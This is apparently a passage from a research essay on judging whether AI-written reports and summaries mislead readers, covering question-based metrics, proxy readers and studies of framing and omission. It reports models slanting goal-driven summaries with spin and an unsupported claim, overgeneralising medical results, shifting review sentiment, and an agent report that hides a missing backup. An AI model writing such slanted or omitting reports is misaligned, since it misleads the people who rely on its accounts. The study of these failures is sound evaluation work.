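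A report can also mislead without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a choice, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to support the decision. They compared a neutral instruction with one that gave the model a role and an institutional goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join a health plan. The facts and their order stayed the same. The test covered 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations.

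All six facts appeared in 96.8% of the neutral summaries and 92.9% of the goal-driven ones. The larger changes were in order and wording. Favourable facts came earlier in the goal-driven summaries for all 12 configurations (significantly for 11), and the wording shifted towards the goal for all of them. In the health-plan example, an annual limit of $8,900 on the family's own costs became "just $8,900", and the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". The summary also claimed that this restriction kept premiums low. That claim was not among the facts, so a consistency check could catch it.

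To see whether people noticed the difference, Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. In 28 of 50 judgements for the high-scoring pairs and 7 of 50 for the low-scoring ones, the annotators said the goal-driven version gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. However, they could see all six facts and were judging how a reasonable recipient would react, so the study did not measure whether readers who had only the summary formed false beliefs.

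Asking readers to state probabilities would not solve this problem on its own. If the question is "What is the annual limit?", readers of both versions give the same correct answer. A question about what follows from the facts is more likely to expose the difference. One example is whether a family with expensive prescriptions could face costs of several thousand dollars in a year.

### Experiments with headlines and hints

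Psychologists have long used questions of this second kind. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment with a news story about stolen jewellery. One version said that the owners' son may have taken it, another only mentioned his recent gambling debts, and a third mentioned him without implicating him. The third version provides a baseline for how often readers suspect the son anyway. After a 20-minute task, participants answered nine factual questions, such as what the police noticed about the bedroom window, and nine inference questions, such as how the thief got into a locked drawer. A reader influenced by the hint about gambling debts might answer that the thief knew where the key was, although this isn't in the story.

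Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were misleading without being plainly false. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students in the first experiment read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent increase within a larger long-term decline. Half the students saw a headline about the decline ("Downward Trend in Burglary Rate"), which was the main point, and half saw one about the recent increase ("Number of Burglaries Going Up"). On a quiz about the story, students who saw the headline about the decline scored 58%, and those who saw the one about the increase scored 46%.

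Misleading headlines affected memory and inference differently. According to the blog StatsChat (2014), misleading headlines on factual articles impaired recall but not inferences, apparently because readers noticed the mismatch and corrected for it. For opinion articles, such as one on genetically modified food, the misleading headline impaired inferences, but Pacific Standard reports no effect on memory. A quiz about the stated facts would therefore have missed the harm done by the misleading headlines on opinion articles.

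Two features of the design limit what the 12-point gap can show about reports. The study had no group without a headline, so part of the gap may come from the good headline helping. The students also had the whole article, so they could have corrected their first impression, which a person who receives only a report could not do.

Readers may be misled even when the correct information is nearby. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers how readers interpret the text after it, and that readers then struggle to revise their first impression. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reached a similar conclusion in a study with 1,674 participants. Comprehension was highest when the full article had an accurate headline, and correcting information within the article was probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline. This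 suggests that a true caveat in the last paragraph of a long report may not correct the impression left by an overly positive first line.

A language model can stand in for a reader who sees only the headline, if its instructions invite inference. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, a model describes what a news preview (a headline and picture) shows and infers what the event means. It then forms a second interpretation from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the information it omits substantially changes the interpretation of the event or its implications. Three people checked the labels on 1,000 test previews and agreed with more than 94% of them. Agreement would probably be lower for ordinary news, because the dataset includes only previews that two different models had labeled the same way.

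### Summaries written by language models

Summaries of research can mislead by dropping the conditions under which a result holds. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One trial had found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A proxy reader would give the same answer from both texts if asked whether the drug helped, but not if asked how long the comparison lasted.

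Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the abstracts, 46 to 93 summaries contained one, depending on the model and prompt. In a separate test on 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

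Asking for accuracy did not reliably help. When the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

These counts describe changes in wording, some of which may not affect any reader's beliefs. For example, a summary counts as broader if it says coffee "does not" increase a certain kind of irregular heartbeat where the study said it "did not". Whether such a sentence misleads also depends on the audience. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

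Other work measures changes of tone or perspective. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) examined news summaries by 27 models and found that several large models imposed an interpretive angle more often than human writers did. It calls such shifts "largely invisible to standard summarization metrics". *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues) found that models changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases, and also tested the effect on people's decisions.

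In that test, 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that readers of summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. That gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes it as "32% more likely" to buy. Whether someone should buy a headset has no correct answer, but these summaries failed Sparck Jones's standard of leading to the same decision as the source.

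The gap is weak evidence about typical summaries, though. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers looked for extreme changes, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with four models, reports that only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. With GPT-3.5, 7.9% of summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were less positive. The experiment therefore shows that a strong change of tone can alter decisions, but not that summaries make people buy more on average.

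### When no question touches the false belief

A proper scoring rule penalises a false belief only if a sampled question touches it. Using the weights w(q) from the general template, the overall effect of a report is

Σ w(q) × (error without the report − error with it).

The manager's beliefs from the server example give these results under three question samplers:

| Question sampler | Report A | Report B |
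|---|---|---|
| All eight questions equally often | −0.065 | +0.260 |
| Weight 0.2 on each good fact, 0.05 on each bad fact | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Only the four good facts | +0.040 | −0.120 |

The second sampler picks questions about the bad facts so rarely that Report A looks harmless. The third raises Report A's score for confirming that the website is up and lowers Report B's for making the manager doubt it. Yet the reader of Report A is still 90% sure that there is a backup, when there isn't one.

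## Does it matter who plays the reader?

Report A does not mention the backup. This misleads only a manager who expects the agent to report a missing one, so the harm depends on who reads it. A question-answering score can therefore change with the reader even if the report stays the same.

### Information that only some readers can use

Suppose the agent's report includes the line "svc-07 exited with code 137", and svc-07 is the billing service. An engineer who knows the list of services learns that billing is down, but a finance officer does not, even though the answer is in the text.

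*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that distinguishes these two readers. Claude Shannon's classic measure doesn't, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could break standard encryption, so by this measure an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text.

*Usable information* instead depends on V, the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to apply. Let Y be the answer to a question and X the text. H_V(Y) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any method in V achieves without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The usable information in X about Y is

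I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose billing fails in half of all moves, and the agent always reports the exit code. Without a report, the best estimate is 0.5 for everyone, which is a loss of 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). The code then has a different value for each reader:

| Reader | Loss with the code | Usable information in the code | Usable information in "billing is down" |
|---|---|---|---|
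| Engineer who knows the codes | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Colleague who reads them correctly 80% of the time | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Finance officer who doesn't know them | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Translating the code into plain words adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it helps two of the three readers. Darrin and colleagues apply to summaries the principle that processing a text cannot add information. This principle therefore doesn't hold for usable information. For a manager with ten minutes, a good report can contain more usable information than the log.

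Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative on average, because they require V to include the option of ignoring the text. It can be negative in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. A proxy reader's gain can be negative even on average, because the reader is one particular method rather than the best in a set, and it may fail to ignore a text that misleads it. One such reader is the manager whose agent never mentions missing backups, and who takes that silence to mean none are missing.

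### The same explanations with three kinds of reader

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) directly compares human and model readers. The readers were 28 people and two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. They predicted how a target model would answer yes/no questions based on StrategyQA, first without and then with the target's explanation of an earlier answer. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which either reasoned before answering or justified their answers afterwards.

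The people saw only GPT-4's explanations. They covered 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four followed set recipes:

| Changed question | Example of the change | People's accuracy without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity word changed | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Context added | The pet in question is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
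| Key term replaced | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | The sea is 4,000 metres higher | 36% | 40% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |

Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points when the target reasoned first and 31.5 points when it justified its answer afterwards. The stronger model gained only 14.9 and 15.6 points. People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may well be chance.

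The rules account for part of this contrast. The models could decline to predict, which counted as wrong, while people had to choose yes or no. Averaging the published results for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning over the seven versions shows where the models' gains came from:

| Reader | Questions attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% → 85% | 84% → 86% | 44% → 74% |
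| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 81% | 84% → 86% | 54% → 70% |
| People (both kinds of explanation) | 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |

With explanations, both models attempted many more questions but were hardly more accurate on those they attempted. If a coin toss replaced every refusal, their gains would shrink to about 13 and 7 points. The newly attempted questions were presumably harder, so steady accuracy may reflect real help. But a reader who had simply been too cautious before would produce the same figures. (A few other rows in the published results show more correct predictions than attempts, so small differences deserve little weight.)

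People's average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, although their accuracy barely changed. The ratings aren't probabilities, but if they corresponded to being 70% and 90% sure of the chosen answer, the average squared error would rise from 0.24 to 0.30. The explanations would then count as harmful under a proper scoring rule. One participant first predicted correctly, but then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would classify police officers as being in danger.

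Readers can also lean too heavily on the target's first answer and predict it again, which Hong and Roth call anchoring. Explanations generally reduced anchoring. When GPT-4's first answer had been wrong, both model readers repeated it 20 to 30 points less often on the questions that language models had written freely, and at most 15 points less often on the other four kinds. Hong and Roth see this as a correction. But the target did repeat its first answer on about half of the freely written questions and about two thirds of those with added context, so fewer repetitions do not necessarily mean better predictions.

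The kind of question that produced the largest gain from explanations also depended on the reader. In four of six settings, the weaker model gained most from questions that replaced a key term. For the stronger model, questions that changed a quantity word were among the best and most consistent choices. People gained most from questions with added context. The stronger model had little room to improve on those questions because it already predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker model.

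The models were also poor substitutes for the human participants. The weaker model made the same predictions as they did in 60% of cases without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger model averaged 57% agreement both with and without explanations, when chance would give about 50%. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their readers followed a narrow rule about what an explanation implies. Hong and Roth's volunteers were students, most of whom used language models regularly, so other people might differ from the models even more.

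### How a model reads differently from a person

A model reader may be able to answer correctly before it reads the summary or explanation. Poché and colleagues tested explanations of a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation linked dentists to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only an academic theme, with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence that someone was not a dentist. The model reader scored 0.712 on average with either one. Explicitly telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the reader could not solve the task on its own.

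Some designs make the reader even more like the target. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a reader with the same architecture as the target and uses the reader's score to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But a reader built like the target may share its knowledge and mistakes, so it may need less explanation than a person would.

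Models also read better than many people. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o outperformed human participants on several parts of a reading comprehension test. A model doesn't get tired or skip the last page, so a summary may score almost as well for a fact in a dense final paragraph as for one in the first line.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) show why this matters for summaries. They recruited 150 people without medical training to read summaries of 50 scientific abstracts. Readers rated the human-written and model-written versions similarly on most qualities, and standard readability formulas favoured the model-written ones. Yet readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after the human-written versions.

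Guo and colleagues also checked ten automatic metrics against these comprehension scores. Only QAEval, the question-answering metric, was a statistically significant predictor. This is encouraging for proxy readers, but two measures of coherence had nearly the same effect and narrowly missed significance. The readers' own ratings predicted comprehension about as well as QAEval did.

Jargon is a particular problem in agents' reports, because the agent has often invented the terms. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, describe a reply by Claude Opus 5 that cites "R07", a label from an index that the person who requested the work had never seen. Their proxy reader, Gemini 3 Flash, gets only what that person has seen. It writes the questions someone would need answered to understand the reply, then tries to answer each with a quotation.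 It rejected 54% of 480 replies by eight models, mostly because one of these questions had no answer.

Five people with research backgrounds judged 300 replies under the same conditions. The proxy's verdict matched the majority's for 82% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.63 among the people. The majority rejected 94% of the replies where the proxy found two or more gaps, but also 26% of those where it found none. Some of that 26% may have failed for another reason, such as not answering the request, which the proxy checks separately. Still, a model can apparently imitate a reader with limited knowledge fairly well if the evaluator specifies exactly what that reader has seen.

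Specifying what a reader infers from an omission is harder. In the backup example, the omission raises the manager's squared error by 0.17, but it would raise the error by 0.36 for someone certain that the agent would mention a missing backup. A model restricted to what the text states would not detect this harm, and a model allowed to make inferences may still react differently from the real manager.

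### Models often agree more with each other than with people

Using several different models as readers may not make up for the flaws of one, because their errors may be similar. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models from 11 companies chose from texts with those that human readers chose. Pairs of models typically agreed more than twice as much as pairs of people. More capable models agreed more with people, but only up to the level at which people agree with each other. Their agreement with other models kept rising beyond that level.

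*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a similar pattern when experts and models ranked 300 summaries of cancer research by relevance. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) also found that models agreed more with each other than with people when rating summaries of themes in text. The models sometimes judged a theme fully supported where people had noticed missing details.

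| Task | People with people | Models with people | Models with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging agents' replies (Jiang and colleagues), kappa | 0.63 | 0.60 | – |
| Ranking cancer summaries (*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*), weighted kappa | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Choosing sentences (Nakayashiki and Watanabe), agreement score | 0.040 | At most the human level | 0.093 |
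| Predicting a model's answers (Hong and Roth), same prediction | – | 57% to 60% | – |
| Predicting a classifier's outputs (Poché and colleagues), same prediction | – | – | About 85% |

The measures differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row. The low agreement among people also matters, because there is no single human reader for a model to match when people want different things from a summary. On cancer summaries, the models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was good.

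### Choosing a better reader

The simplest remedy is to measure uplift, which subtracts the reader's score without the report and so removes credit for answers the reader could already give. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes this idea by measuring the usable information in a text beyond what a baseline provides. Uplift can't show how much the report would have taught someone who knew less. And if the reader ignores the report because it can solve the task alone, a useful report and an empty one score the same.

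Unfamiliar or invented material reduces this problem, because the reader can't have learned the answers in training. The log of a private server move already has this advantage, though a model can still guess that the agent took a backup, since most competent agents do. But even with new material, a model can process jargon and dense text that might put off a human reader, and invented cases may be unlike those that real readers meet.

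A weaker reader may help when the goal is to measure how readable a text is. *JRE-L* (2025) describes a system for writing popular science articles. Its developers first asked a model to rate readability directly, but the results were unsatisfactory. They then had a smaller model read each article and write notes explaining its key terms, assuming that a clearer article would lead to better notes. But a small model does not necessarily struggle with the same things as a person. In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations produced small gains for three of the four readers, but not for Llama 3.1 8B.

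Using several readers protects against the quirks of any one model. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five readers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, changing the reader altered the size of the gains, but step-by-step reasoning still ranked first. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025) found a panel of models quite effective at approximating which summaries lay readers preferred, though people can prefer a summary without understanding it.

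The benefit of a panel depends on how similar its members' errors are. If k readers have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one reader. Five readers with independent errors reduce the variance to 20%, but with a correlation of 0.8 they only reduce it to 84%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the readers share, such as knowing too much.

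Only people can reveal such a shared bias. Jiang and colleagues ran a useful check with human annotators after a second model had rewritten the agents' replies. Five annotators judged original and rewritten replies at 83 points in the agents' work, without knowing which was which. Their rejection rate was 52% for the original replies and 32% for the rewritten ones. The proxy's rejection rate had dropped from 52% to 36% on a larger set, so its estimate of the change was correct in direction and roughly correct in size.

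Such checks need many participants when the effect is small. To detect a true gain of two percentage points at around 62% accuracy, a standard test with 80% power needs roughly 9,000 independent answers with explanations and as many without. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 4,563 participants read original or simplified versions of 31 texts and answered questions about them, but few projects can recruit that many people. Evaluators may also need to recruit extra participants because some answer carelessly. Guo and colleagues kept only 459 of 1,346 complete responses for their stricter analyses, after removing those with failed attention checks or unusual completion times.

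A check of a proxy against human readers also applies only to the kinds of reader and report used in it. The annotators in the study by Jiang and colleagues stood in for someone who knows the field, so their agreement with the proxy is weak evidence that it would match a customer who doesn't. Evaluators need to repeat the check when the writing model changes, especially if developers have trained that model on one proxy reader's scores.

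## Where do the questions come from, and what do they miss?

Even an ideal proxy reader can only answer the questions it is given. The table compares six sources of test questions. Its last column shows how likely each source is to produce a question about the missing backup in the server example.

| Origin | What comes up too often | What rarely or never comes up | The missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|
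| Reference summary | What its author considered important | Whatever the author left out | Only if the author mentioned it |
| Phrases in the source | Names and things the text mentions often | Things that did not happen | No |
| The report itself | What the writer chose to include | Omissions | Not from Report A |
| A language model asked for "key" questions | Prominent content | Details that look minor | Perhaps |
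| Records of what readers asked | Common concerns of past readers | Dangers that nobody suspected | Only if an earlier reader worried about it |
| Critics who compare report and source | Small omissions | Flaws the critic does not notice or cannot put into words | Perhaps |

### Blind spots

A log records what an agent did. The agent in the example took no backup and never checked the customer records, so the log has no entry for either. A program that turns phrases from the source into questions may produce one about which service failed, but it can't produce any about these two omissions, which are two of the four bad facts.

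Questions drawn from the report miss more. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has a language model write four yes/no questions about the key facts in a summary, at least one of them with the answer "no". The model then answers them from the article. It is told that the summary alone should ideally be enough to answer every question, which rules out questions about anything the summary omits. Report A would pass every such question, just as it passed the sentence-by-sentence check.

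A language model that reads the source can generate better questions, because it can use general knowledge of what usually matters in a server move, and it might include a question about backups without being told to. But *LongSumEval* instructs the model to write questions about key information rather than trivial details, so the model has to separate the two without being given the reader's goal.

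A fact's position in the text may also affect whether a question covers it. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) had ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each write 20 security questions about each of three documents. Both models drew a disproportionate share of their questions from the beginning and end. Three documents are too few to generalize from, and security questions have a different purpose from test questions. But the same bias would be harmful with agents' logs, where a failure can easily occur in the middle.

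Collecting readers' real questions avoids guessing what interests them, but it is expensive. Cachola and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional networks instead of using crowdworkers, who would have had to invent a need for information. They obtained 140 sessions with genuine queries, but these reflect the people who took part, most of whom were in research, medicine and technology.

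Records also depend on what earlier reports contained. If every past report gave the cost of a move, nobody would have needed to ask about it. A test built from those records would give the cost almost no weight, and a writer trying to score well might then leave it out.

### Are the questions themselves sound?

A question can also be faulty in itself. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, checked 100 questions that models had written about Wikipedia passages, usually to fit a given answer. They found some error in 42 of them. Of these, 20 did not match the intended answer, 13 were ambiguous and eight asked for information that was not in the passage. (One question could have several errors.)

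One passage mentions a company of 40 men under William Trent and a French force of 500. A model asked to write a question with the answer "40" produced "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" Duquesne was the French governor, so a careful reader would not answer 40 and would lose the point. A question like this takes up a place in the test without distinguishing between accurate reports, since none of them get credit for it.

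Three annotators rated 3,000 questions, written by people and 14 model set-ups, from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including clarity and answerability. The best model, GPT-4 with examples to follow, was about as good as people, averaging 2.93 compared with 2.92 for the human-written questions. GPT-3.5 without examples scored only 2.16 for matching the intended answer. These results are dated, because most of the set-ups were much weaker than current systems.

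Human-written questions are also an imperfect standard. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions in Portuguese, participants judged 33 of 40 human-written questions answerable. The most common problem across human-written and automatically generated questions was that the text contained an answer but none of the options matched it.

Newer generators write much more reliable individual questions, but a set of them can still leave out one that a reader needs. Human evaluators in *LongSumEval*, for example, found that 92% of the questions were about important content and that 98% could be answered from the document, but that many of the question sets were incomplete.

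Evaluators can't yet rely on another model alone to check the quality of questions. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *ErrEval* that language models tend to overrate flawed questions. They trained a small model to identify ten kinds of error, such as vagueness or a factual mistake, and gave its diagnosis to the grading model. This raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.37 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best of four graders. People gave most questions in that test nearly full marks, which makes a high correlation hard to reach, but 0.41 is still too low to replace human checks.

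### Three faults in counterfactual questions

For explanations, the sampler has to choose counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues identify three faults in earlier ways of choosing them.

Many tests change too little of the input to reveal that an explanation is false. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants only if they are under 25 and also ask to borrow more than four times their income. A 40-year-old who asks for twice his income gets the loan. He would still get it if he were 22, or if he asked for six times his income, but not if both were true. A test that starts from this applicant and changes one feature at a time would not catch the false explanation "I approve everyone".

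Other tests change the input in irrelevant or incoherent ways. If an evaluator inserts a random word into the loan application, the decision will probably stay the same, and a reader can predict this without any explanation. An incoherent change, such as the combination of age and menopause described earlier, may alter the decision, but the model's response to an impossible patient is poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

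Questions made by changing the original case can also test outside knowledge, as the earlier question about the pea and the dollar bill did. Mayne and colleagues attribute this fault to new cases that differ too much from the original.

Larger changes can expose rules that combine several features, but they also make it more likely that the answer depends on something there was no reason to include in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues use real rows with at most two differences, which is a compromise. They also require a mix of correct answers among the new cases.

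Real data can also miss parts of a model's behavior. Rows that differ in only two features may not reveal a rule that depends on three. The data also can't show whether the model relies on something the table doesn't record, such as an applicant's name, or how it treats a combination of features that never occurs in the table. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the quality and relevance of the chosen cases.

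### How often a rare question comes up

Even a question that the sampler can produce may be missing from a particular test. If a question has weight w and the sampler makes n independent draws, the probability that it never comes up is

P(missed) = (1 − w)ⁿ.

One of the samplers in the server example gave the backup question a weight of 0.05. A sample of 20 questions misses it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To bring this below 5%, the evaluator needs more than ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4 draws, so at least 59. For a small weight w, a good rule of thumb is 3/w draws.

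| Weight of the question | Missed in 12 draws | Missed in 20 draws | Draws needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (one of eight equal questions) | 20% | 7% | 23 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 89% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

*LongSumEval* asks at most twelve questions about a document. Twelve questions drawn at random would miss the backup question more than half the time.

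The problem is less severe for an evaluator who wants to compare two writing systems. With 1,000 reports and 20 questions about each, a question with weight 0.05 comes up about 1,000 times. The evaluator can then see that a system regularly misleads readers about backups, but only by looking at the results for each kind of question separately. An increase of 0.17 in the error on this question raises the overall average error by only 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085.

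In the last row of the table, w is 0, so (1 − w)ⁿ is 1 for every n and more draws don't help. For the program that turns phrases into questions, w is 0 for events that never happened. A language model can have the same problem. *LongSumEval* sets its model's randomness almost to zero to keep the scores stable, so if the model doesn't ask about the backup the first time, it will most likely produce the same questions on the next attempt.

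An evaluator who already knows that a rare question is important can draw it more often and give it less weight in the score to compensate. Suppose the sampler draws the backup question with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05. Multiplying each question's credit by the ratio of its old probability to its new one, which is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for the backup question, leaves the expected score unchanged. The chance of missing the backup question in 20 draws falls from 36% to 0.3%. But this method helps only with questions the evaluator has already thought of, so it cannot provide a guarantee for the worst case.

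### Critics who look for flaws

An evaluator can have a critic compare the report with the source and point out what is wrong or missing, instead of writing questions in advance. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to do this. One of their passages is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only its last words reveal that he is a character in the game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. Leaving that out would clearly mislead a reader.

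The main experiment tested whether such critiques help people. It used summaries that answered a specific question about a text, such as what the setting of a story is. For each question there were three summaries:

- one by the model
- one by a person who did the task honestly
- one by the same person with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect

Six people looked for flaws, one for each combination of summary and condition. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt or edit them. The people who had planted the flaws then checked whether the others had found them and judged which of the criticisms were valid:

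| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row is the most convincing because the planted flaws were known in advance, so people can't have reached 45% just by accepting whatever the model suggested. Both percentages have a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the model's own summaries. People criticised 54% of these summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

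Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, which questions drawn from a report can't detect. However, the largest increase was in minor criticisms. The model had to produce a critique even for a perfect summary, and every summary leaves something out. The number of omissions a critic lists is therefore a poor score unless somebody also judges how much each one matters.

More than half of the planted flaws went unnoticed even with help. One reason may be that a model can recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To test this, Saunders and colleagues chose the better of two summaries using either the model's own estimate of whether each had a flaw or people's judgement of how serious the model's written critique was. Using the model's estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink as models became larger. Hidden knowledge about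 flaws may not account for the whole gap, because the model may also have relied on cues such as writing style. On two artificial tasks, including addition, the critiques worked better than the estimates.

Later results with related methods, described in earlier sections, are mixed. The models in *What's Left Unsaid?* did not reliably spot harmful omissions, while Jiang and colleagues had more success with the narrower task of finding gaps that make an agent's reply hard to understand.

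*LongSumEval* uses unanswered questions as critiques for revising summaries. It reports that among patent summaries with an initial coverage score below 0.60, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.79 after revision. But the same module supplied both the critiques and the score, so the writer had probably already received the questions used to test its revision. For scientific papers, the average consistency score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after revision, which suggests that some of the added material was wrong.

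### Letting readers choose

Only the reader knows their goal, which is a reason to let them choose the questions. A finance officer could ask about the budget, and an engineer could ask whether the old server is still running. Mayne and colleagues count this as an advantage of models' own explanations, since users can question the model further in a conversation. But follow-up questions are useful only while someone can still consult the source, so they don't help an agent that takes over a week later with only the report.

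Readers can also state their goal before the writer starts. In a study by Cachola and colleagues, volunteers described their expertise, research area and intended use, then typed a query. Two models each wrote two summaries of the same ten abstracts, one with this profile and one without it. With the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, readers preferred the summary written with the profile at odds of 1.86 to 1, or about 65% of the time. The confidence interval for the odds runs from 1.01 to 3.42, so the advantage could be very small.

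Having a model work out a reader's questions from the same profile was less successful. Cachola and colleagues tested a score called Persona Recall, in which a model lists what the reader needs to know and checks how much of the list the summary covers. The score's agreement with readers' choices was −0.15 with one model and −0.09 with another, where 0 means chance agreement. Cachola and colleagues suggest that the needs a model lists may not match the reader's own, and that the score wrongly treats every need as equally important. Both models were fairly modest by current standards, so stronger ones may predict readers' needs better. Readers may also have preferred a summary for reasons other than the information in it.

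The main objection to relying on readers for questions is that they cannot ask about a danger they do not suspect. A misleading report makes this worse. Report A raised the manager's probability of a backup from 80% to 90%. If the manager asks about a backup only when less than 85% sure that there is one, the report stops the manager from asking and learning the truth.

Readers and critics can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Saunders and colleagues point out that when people have different preferences, a good critic lets each person pick out the criticisms they care about without having to find them all. In the server example, a critic could list the missing backup, the billing failure and the unchecked customer records. The finance officer could ignore the list, while the manager would learn about the backup without having suspected a problem. But a list of everything the report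 omits would be almost as long as the log, so the critic has to decide what to leave out, often without knowing who will read the list.

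## Can a fixed set of questions cover goals nobody has stated?

A fixed set of questions can cover unstated goals only if somebody limits in advance what those goals may be. The evaluator has to know how far readers' priorities may differ from those used to sample the questions, or which details no reader will need, but doesn't have to know each reader's goal. Without such a limit, a report that leaves anything out may fail some possible reader.

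### How much a change of priorities can cost

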